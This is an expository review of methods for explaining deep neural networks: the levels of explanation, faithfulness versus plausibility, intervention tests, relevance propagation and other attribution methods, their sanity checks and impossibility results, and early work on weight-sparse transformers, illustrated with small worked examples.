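# Explaining deep neural networks at three levels: structure, components and written accounts

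## The three levels and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so programmers don't write those steps as rules. The trained network may work very well even though nobody, including its makers, can say how. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain how such networks produce their outputs.

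The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in the commonest design passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Inputs of 2 and 3 give −1.5, which becomes 0. The neuron's output is called its activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. A "deep" network has many layers.

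Many image networks use convolutional filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the whole picture, producing a map of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. (The word "unit" covers both a single neuron and a single filter.) According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, uses about 50 million learned numbers and ten billion operations to classify one picture. It has about 100 layers, each of which computes between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel.

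Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models, as Jumelet (2024) explains in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, use the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, pick one, add it to the text and repeat. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design in which the computation at one token can draw directly on every earlier token. Attention heads move this information between tokens. For each token, the model also keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention head and every block of neurons takes its input from this list and adds its result to it. An activation in a language model is therefore often a vector rather than a single number.

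Anyone who holds the network can look up all of these numbers. That is already an explanation of a kind, and a useless one.

### Three things an explanation can be about

In 2019 Feiyu Xu and colleagues published a short survey of explainable AI that described three approaches. The first makes the parts of the network transparent. Their illustration colours each neuron by its activation to show which parts are active for a given input. The second learns the meaning of components, for instance by finding a neuron that a certain part of an object often activates. The third generates text that a person can read as the grounds for a decision. We call these the structure, component and written-account levels.

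If a network labels a photograph "zebra", a structure-level explanation would show how influence passed from the pixels through particular neurons to the label, as relevance propagation attempts to do. A component-level explanation might claim that one filter in the fifth layer stands for stripes. A written account might read "this is a zebra because it has black and white stripes". Any one of these explanations could be right while the others are wrong.

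Xu and colleagues also separate transparency design, which concerns how a model functions and mainly serves developers, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns why a particular result came out and mainly serves users. This distinction is common in the field, but papers define it differently. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) uses transparency for explanations of a model's internal functioning and post-hoc interpretation for explanations of its behaviour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead separates models that are interpretable by design from models that need an external technique, and it counts text explanations among the external techniques. A circuit (a small set of connected components that together carry out one task) extracted from a trained language model could therefore be classed as transparency, because it describes internal functioning, or as post-hoc,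 because it was extracted after training. Knowing which class an explanation belongs to reveals little about whether it is true, and the two classes do not correspond to the three levels.

Gilpin and colleagues have three categories of their own. Explanations of processing answer "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", which they compare to a program's execution trace, the record of the steps it ran. Explanations of representation answer "What information does the network contain?", which they compare to describing a program's data structures. The third category, explanation-producing systems, includes networks designed to be easier to explain.

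Processing and representation correspond fairly well to the structure and component levels, except that Gilpin and colleagues count proxy models as explanations of processing. LIME, the best-known example, varies an input many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. It links input to output without using the neurons or structure in between.

The category of explanation-producing systems hardly matches the written-account level, because it is defined by how a network was made, while Xu and colleagues sort by the form of the explanation. The category includes networks that write a "because" sentence, but also networks with explicit attention and networks trained so that each dimension carries a separate meaning, neither of which produces a sentence. It also excludes text that a separate model writes about a network that wasn't designed to be explained.

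David Marr, who studied vision, proposed an older scheme with three levels for analysing any information-processing system. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates them for neural networks. The computational level describes the goal of the computation and why it is the right one. The algorithmic level describes the representations and the procedure. The implementation level describes the physical realisation. For example, adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, is a task at the computational level. One algorithm for it is to add the numbers, then subtract 12 if the sum is over 12. Cogs or transistors can implement that algorithm.

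The scheme has helped settle disputes. Earlier analyses of networks trained on this sort of clock arithmetic had reported circuits that seemed incompatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that these circuits share one solution at Marr's computational level but differ at the levels below it.

Researchers disagree about where neural network explanations belong in Marr's scheme. Jumelet puts tests of behaviour at the computational level and circuits at the implementational level. He puts both attribution of a prediction to its inputs and probing at the algorithmic level. Probing means training a small classifier on activations to see what information they hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the implementation level to be the matrix multiplications and the hardware. They think there is nothing left to find out about these, and that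 the explanations worth having lie above this level. A circuit is therefore implementational for Jumelet but algorithmic for Ayonrinde and Jaburi. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this is because neural networks blur the line between the two levels. Calling circuits algorithmic seems better in most cases, since a circuit that comes with an account of what each part does describes steps, and the same steps could run on other weights.

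| Level | What the explanation gives | Nearest in Gilpin and colleagues | Nearest in Marr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | How activity or influence passes through the parts to the output | Processing, without the proxy models | Algorithmic or implementational, depending on the author |
| Component | What a neuron, filter or direction stands for | Representation | Algorithmic, which includes representations |
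| Written account | Sentences a person can read | Some explanation-producing systems | None |

Marr's levels divide up the system, so they have no place for the written account, which can be about any of them. A written account may also describe nothing about the network if its only connection to the network is being displayed alongside it.

### Faithful and convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge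 takes to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than if it looked like nonsense.

Showing an explanation to people does not test whether it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether it matched would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with a human's own reasons also fails, because a model may reach the right answer in a way no human would, and an explanation of a wrong answer should show the faulty reasoning behind it.

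Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis of a prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

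This is a particular problem for written accounts. Gilpin and colleagues suggest comparing explanations of processing with the original model, but for explanation-producing systems they suggest human evaluation and detecting biases. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human evaluation measures plausibility. If so, written accounts, which are the easiest explanations to believe, are also the ones the field has most often tested for plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explainer may want to persuade people whether or not the explanation is faithful.

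Full faithfulness isn't a realistic demand. A list of every weight and operation would be perfectly accurate, but nobody could follow it, which is why Gilpin and colleagues want to judge methods across the whole range from simple to complete. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means it will be wrong for some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which region of inputs.

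Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness is a stronger condition, which an explanation meets to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own activations there, over a stated set of inputs. For example, one pocket calculator might multiply 7 by 8 by adding 8 seven times, while another looks the answer up in a table. A description of the first predicts every output of the second but is wrong about how it works. Much of the older literature does not account for this possibility. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests assumed, among other things, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They set out this assumption without defending it, and the calculators are a counterexample.

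### Testing a claim by changing the network

If neither human opinion nor matching outputs can show that an explanation is faithful, researchers can change something inside the network and check whether the effects are the ones the explanation predicts. This is called an intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes as its standard an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A trace of the model's activity suggested that a feature for "Texas", meaning a direction in its activations that represents the concept, became active on the way to the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the trace had been wrong about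 the intermediate step, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means setting an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines two tests that follow from this. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

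A toy case makes the difference plain. Let neuron s have an activation of 1 when an animal has stripes on its body, and neuron t an activation of 1 when it has stripes on its legs. Two networks combine them into a "zebra" score:

Network A: score = max(0, s + t − 1)

Network B: score = min(1, s + t)

A photograph of a zebra gives s = t = 1, and both networks return a score of 1. Ablating s changes the score in A to max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so s is necessary there. In B the score stays at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so s is not necessary. If we keep s and set t to zero, A returns 0 and B returns 1, so s is sufficient in B but not in A. Someone who ablated only one of them at a time in B would see no change in the score and might conclude that the network uses neither, even though ablating both brings the score to 0.

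The replacement value also matters. If s and t are both 1 for the half of the test photographs that show zebras and both 0 for the rest, the average of s is 0.5, and replacing s with its average in network A leaves a score of 0.5 rather than 0. The choice often matters less in real models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares replacing neurons with zeros and with their averages in language model circuits. For circuits chosen by one attribution method, the necessity score was 0.49 either way. For those chosen by another, it was 0.50 with zeros and 0.45 with averages. But in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using averages instead of zeros lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.36 and from 0.48 to 0.39.

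In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with one copied from a run on another input, rather than with zero or an average. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the method using logic gates much like networks A and B. Noising, which copies activations from the run on a plain horse into the zebra run, finds both neurons in A and neither in B. Denoising copies in the opposite direction and finds both neurons in B and neither in A. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) associates noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency.

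Sufficiency also has a harsher test, which is to set every component outside the proposed circuit to zero and check whether the behaviour remains. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies this test to a model of proteins. A milder test is steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to an activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as suggesting necessity "on a distribution" and steering as suggesting sufficiency "in a context". These qualifications matter because a result on one set of inputs may not hold on another.

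Networks like B do exist. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of very simple stories, each with one word that the model strongly expects next. At 20 neurons, the circuits on their own gave that word on average 1.01 times the probability it had in the full model, and 14 of the 16 reached at least 0.95. Ablating the same circuits cut the probability to a fifth or less in 11 of the 16. For some words, "mirror" and "read" among them, a small circuit reproduced the prediction and yet much of the probability remained after its removal, a sign that other pathways support the same word. (The paper's name for the first score is faithfulness, in the behavioural sense.)

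A successful intervention can mislead in the opposite direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recounts a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changes a model's answer through a route the model did not previously use. Suppose, for example, that the output is w + v, where w is 1 for striped animals and v is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Another neuron, u, is 1 for striped animals but connects to nothing. Someone patches along a direction that mixes u and v equally, from a striped animal (u = 1, v = 0) into a plain one (u = 0, v = 0). The striped state's component along this direction is 0.5 in u and 0.5 in v, so the patch raises the output on the plain animal from 0 to 0.5. The patch seems to have found the stripe mechanism, but the unpatched network's output depends on stripes only through w.

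A patch that changes the output shows one way to influence the output. Saying that it also identifies the mechanism is a further claim, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often present the first finding as if it were the second. Running both kinds of test narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because the results depend on which interventions were tried.

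### The question at each level

At the structure level, an explanation is faithful if the trace shows the real computation. Even the Dallas experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the researchers drew their trace in a substitute model, trained to imitate the original with parts that are easier to read. They measured the effect of the intervention in the original model, which Šekrst and Geld accept as a partly independent check, but the "Texas" feature belongs to the substitute.

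A component's label is faithful if the network uses the component as the label says. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for an activation to count as representing a property. First, the activation must carry information about the property, so that a probe could read it off. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so that inserting the activation where the property is absent makes the network more likely to act as if it were present. Neuron u in the last example meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second. A label drawn only from the pictures that activate a neuron establishes just the first condition.

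A written account has to report what produced the output, and fluency is no evidence that it does. Gilpin and colleagues review a system for answering questions about images in which the network makes its decision first and then writes an explanation based on that decision. Some newer methods start from the network's internal state. A natural language autoencoder, for example, uses one language model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. The text counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does. A description that mentions stripes might distinguish the zebra photograph's activation from thousands of others, even if the label depended on the grass in the background.

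## Tracing a prediction back through the layers

The simplest way to display a network at work, used in Xu and colleagues' survey, is to colour each neuron by its activation. The colours don't show which neurons affected the output, because a neuron affects it only through its outgoing weights. A neuron with an activation of 8 and an outgoing weight of zero could be the brightest in the picture and still contribute nothing.

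Attribution methods work back from the output to the input. They give each pixel, word or measurement a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For an image, these scores form a heatmap.

### Sensitivity and relevance

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the main methods work:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the activations are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output f is 3 + 2 = 5. Colouring by activation makes h₁ look three times as important as h₂, although h₁ contributes 3 to the output and h₂ contributes 2.

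Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. The sensitivity of input i is the absolute value of the output's gradient with respect to that input, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both hidden neurons by 0.1, so f rises by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, a rate of 3. Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises h₁ by 0.1 but lowers h₂ by 0.1, so f falls by 0.1, a rate of −1. The sensitivities are therefore 3 and 1.

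A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed, which isn't the same as explaining the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied networks that play the video game Breakout and found that the gradient peaked close to the ball rather than on it. They interpreted the peaks as the places where the ball would have to be to change the network's score estimate most. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of a network processing a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient for "barbell" changes much faster from frame to frame than the prediction does.

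Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. It starts with the output value and passes it down one layer at a time. Each neuron splits the relevance it has received among the neurons below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution that neuron i made to it (its activation times the connecting weight). For any neuron j, the fractions in the brackets add up to 1, so j passes on all the relevance it received. The total is therefore the same in every layer, and the relevances of the inputs add up to f. Samek and colleagues compare this conservation property to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. It is exact only if the neurons have no constant term, since a constant term absorbs some of the relevance.

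In the example, the output of 5 gives h₁ a relevance of 3 and h₂ a relevance of 2. h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it passes back 2 and 1. h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1, so the fractions are 2/1 and −1/1, and it passes back 4 and −2. The totals are 6 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, which add up to the output of 5.

In networks of this kind, without constants, a shortcut is to multiply each input by its gradient, which here gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × −1 = −1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that this gives the same result as the basic rule.

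### Relevance and the effect of removal

An input's relevance can differ from the amount the output falls when that input is set to zero. The relevance of x₁ is 6, but setting x₁ to zero gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so f = 1 and the output falls by 4. The two do match for x₂, which has a relevance of −1. Setting x₂ to zero gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2, so f = 6 and the output rises by 1.

The mismatch for x₁ arises because h₂ switches off as x₁ falls to 0. As x₁ falls from 2 to 1, both hidden neurons shrink and f falls by 3. h₂ then stays at zero, so f falls by only 1 more as x₁ falls from 1 to 0. A drop of 6 would require h₂ to go negative, which it can't. Relevance and removal agree for x₂ because removing it switches no neuron on or off. Under the basic rule, relevance divides the output among the inputs for the present pattern of active and inactive neurons. It equals the causal effect of removing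 an input only if the removal leaves that pattern intact. In a deep network, blanking out part of a photograph will usually change the pattern in many places.

Other methods divide the same output differently. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's difference from the baseline. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. A popular tool named SHAP approximates them. In the example, adding x₁ first raises f from 0 to 6, and adding it after x₂ raises f from 1 to 5, so its Shapley value is the average of 6 and 4, which is 5. Adding x₂ first raises f by 1 and adding it second lowers f by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. LRP also has several versions, including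 the γ rule, which favours positive contributions by multiplying the positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the shares.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 | – |
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| LRP, γ rule with γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs set to zero | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fall in f when this input alone is set to zero | 4 | −1 | 3 |

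Four of these rows sum to the output, but x₂'s contribution is negative, positive or zero depending on the row. Conservation therefore rules out some answers but isn't enough to determine which one is right.

Removing an input directly tests its effect on the prediction, but this is slow. Samek and colleagues timed explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier, and got 204.1 explanations per second from LRP, 5.8 from Integrated Gradients and 2.4 from occlusion, which blanks out one patch of the picture after another. Removing inputs one at a time also misses any input whose information is duplicated elsewhere.

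### The horse and the copyright tag

Heatmaps have exposed real faults, despite their theoretical problems. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures patterns in small patches of the picture, summarises them with a statistical model and applies a linear classifier to the summary.

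The deep network did clearly better over all 20 classes, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against the Fisher classifier's 59.99%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the object above those that don't. But on horses the two were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%. Anyone judging by these scores alone would have concluded that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

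In the LRP heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher classifier's lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found such tags in about 20% of the benchmark's horse pictures. The Fisher classifier no longer detected a horse when they edited the tag out of a horse picture, but it did detect one when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network's output.

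The heatmap led to the hypothesis that the classifier used the tag, and the edited pictures tested it. That conclusion would stand even if LRP were unreliable in general. The heatmaps for the Fisher classifier didn't obey conservation, because Bach and colleagues added a stabilising constant to the denominator of the rule. They chose that version because it did best when they disturbed the regions it marked and measured the fall in the score.

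The deep network had its own flaw, which people looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by grouping similar heatmaps automatically. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the relevance was along the borders, where the software had padded the picture to make it square. Around aeroplanes, this padding is mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

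### Does the map depend on the network?

A heatmap that traces the outline of a horse looks right, but so does the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether heatmaps change when the network does. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. After each stage, they measured how similar the new heatmaps were to the originals. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

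Plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which adds up the last convolutional layer's activation maps, each weighted by its average gradient. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the layers, produced nearly the same heatmap from the ruined network as from the trained one. A variant of GradCAM that multiplies its map by the Guided Backpropagation map failed in the same way.

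With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird in the test picture stayed recognisable in the heatmap long afterwards. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture can remain visible in the heatmap whatever the gradient is. In an image of a digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so it gets a value of zero even from a network with random weights.

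In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks got over 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

How much a pass or fail on the weight test means is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the pictures used. On purpose-built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed. A pass is weak evidence in any case, because every method in the table above depends on the weights, and they still give x₂ different signs.

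### Removing what the map marks

A more demanding test deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and checks whether the prediction score collapses. Samek and colleagues call this pixel-flipping and count a faster fall as a sign of greater faithfulness, but they also found a weakness in the test. The score fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, yet a picture of a dog looked almost intact after 10% of its pixels were removed. The method had picked out pixels to which the network was oversensitive, so deleting them lowered the score without removing the dog.

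Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raise a broader objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Accuracy may drop simply because the network wasn't trained on pictures full of blanked-out pixels. To separate this effect from the loss of information, they replace the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture with the average colour, then train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures. If accuracy still falls, the replaced pixels held information that the remaining ones didn't.

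Their figures for random deletion show how much this matters. ResNet-50 reaches 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random and no retraining, its accuracy drops to 0.5%. After retraining on equally damaged pictures, it reaches 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three large sets of photographs, deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of a picture, did worse than a single heatmap. The only rankings that clearly beat chance came from squaring the noisy heatmaps before averaging them or from taking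 their variance.

The popular methods may still be useful, because the test measures whether information is missing from the pictures, not what one particular network used. If someone deleted the copyright tag from every horse picture and retrained the Fisher classifier, it might well learn from the riders and hurdles and score almost as high as before. A heatmap that had correctly marked the tag would then fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the original one and that redundant pixels can hide a drop in accuracy. They reply that a drop is good evidence for the ranking when it occurs, and that testing at many levels of deletion should reveal the point at which the redundant pixels run out.

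The test also seems to favour blurry heatmaps, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes as persistent. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar evidence from applying removal and retraining to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM, whose maps are smooth, slightly outscored the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. Removing pixels according to a smooth map deletes whole regions, which leaves fewer neighbouring pixels from which a new network could recover the missing ones.

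### A limit on what attributions can reveal

The experiments above don't rule out that a better method would pass. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that no method in a large family can pass when put to one common use. The family consists of methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

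The common use is to infer what would happen if one input changed a little. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some figure. A hospital wants to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Two functions of a single input show the difficulty:

P(x) = max(0, x)

Q(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

P and Q are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method has to give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 raises P and lowers Q. The attribution depends on the values at the two end points, while the applicant is asking about the slope at one of them. The plain gradient at x = 1 is 1 for P and −1 for Q, so it distinguishes the two.

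The theorem generalises this. Take any two local behaviours that a user wants to distinguish, such as rising and falling. If the class of models is rich enough, which ordinary neural networks are, some pair of models shows these two behaviours and receives the same attribution. Any rule for reading attributions then satisfies, in the worst case,

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate

which is what guessing achieves. Zero attributions are no safer. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. In the small network above, x₂ has a Shapley value of exactly 0, and setting it to zero raises the output by 1.

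Since this is a worst-case result, trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. They didn't test relevance propagation, though its conservation rule imposes a similar requirement to completeness.

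*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with one group of correlated inputs, and finds that attributing to groups of inputs rather than single ones avoids it. Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose settling on the exact question and then querying the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a dependence on ten pixels of a watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. That is a lot of queries for one question about one picture, but the method comes with a guarantee.

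### Attention weights as explanations

An attention head gives each word it can draw on a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum Σαᵢvᵢ of the vectors vᵢ that it computes from those words. Using the weights directly as a heatmap of which words mattered can mislead in the same way as colouring neurons by activation, because a word's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0 and 10, the output is 1, and all of it comes from the word with the smaller weight.

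In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argue against treating attention weights as explanations. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with an attention layer on top. On several classification and question-answering tasks, the attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For many individual texts, they could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two conflicting heatmaps go with the same prediction, it is hard to call either the reason for it.

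Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned alongside all its others. Weights chosen separately for each text don't belong to any network that training produced, so their existence reveals little about the trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words, and this was harder than the text-by-text search had suggested. They also fixed both sets of weights in place inside a simpler model, where the original weights were more useful than the substitutes. They conceded that on some tasks a network with equal weights for all words did just as well, so attention has nothing to explain in those tasks. They also rejected the idea that an explanation has to be the only one possible.

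The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter give good reason to think that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary. That doesn't mean a weight measures a word's share of the prediction, and the example with 0.9 and 0.1 shows why it can't in general. Weights in large transformers are also harder to interpret because, after the first layer, the vector at one word's position contains information from other words.

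### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly tries to carry relevance through the whole transformer instead of reading off attention. This was difficult because LRP needs a suitable rule for every kind of operation, and each new network design introduced new operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic tensor operations, the small steps from which software builds any network. These rules cover 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio, including all 1,787 in Llama 3.2-1B. Relevance can now be computed for almost any network, but this doesn't establish whether the resulting values are faithful.

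Several papers report gains in faithfulness. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the words each one ranks highest, in tasks of factual recall, reading comprehension and film reviews. Its propagation method beats gradients, Integrated Gradients and three attention-based heatmaps on every task. The lead is largest on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words and the other methods' results get much worse. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) studies answers that a model reasons out over many words, and links the attributions for each word into a graph. The linked attributions were more faithful than unlinked ones in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average.

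LRP itself also performs best in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which masks genes in the input of models trained on cell data. However, the study used the same kind of test to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model, which probably improved LRP's results.

All of these results come from masking inputs without retraining the model, so they are open to the objection that Hooker and colleagues raised in 2018. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes that objection in its definition of a faithful attribution. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs (validity).

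By this standard, the relevance of 6 for x₁ fails on agreement if the intervention sets x₁ to zero and the tolerance is below 2. The paper argues that gradient methods in general fail on agreement, because people ask about larger changes than a gradient describes, and that masking methods fail on validity. No attribution method can repair validity after training. The model has to be trained on masked text, so its designers have to plan for the explanation beforehand.

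## Training a network so that its wiring can be read

Designers can also change a network's wiring to make it easier to explain. If training left only a few connections, a person might be able to read the computation directly from the weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent, which together give a standard for such a network.

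Simulatability concerns the whole model, and requires that a person given the model's parameters could work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability concerns the parts, and requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For instance, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients whose blood pressure is above a certain value. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem.

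Ordinary deep networks are far from the first of these. A person doing one operation per second would need over 300 years to work through the ten billion that ResNet performs on a single picture. But Lipton doesn't think that simpler models are transparent by nature. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to work through than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

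### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The models are close in design to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and were trained on Python code. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The aim here was a few dozen connections per neuron, according to OpenAI's plain account of the same work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

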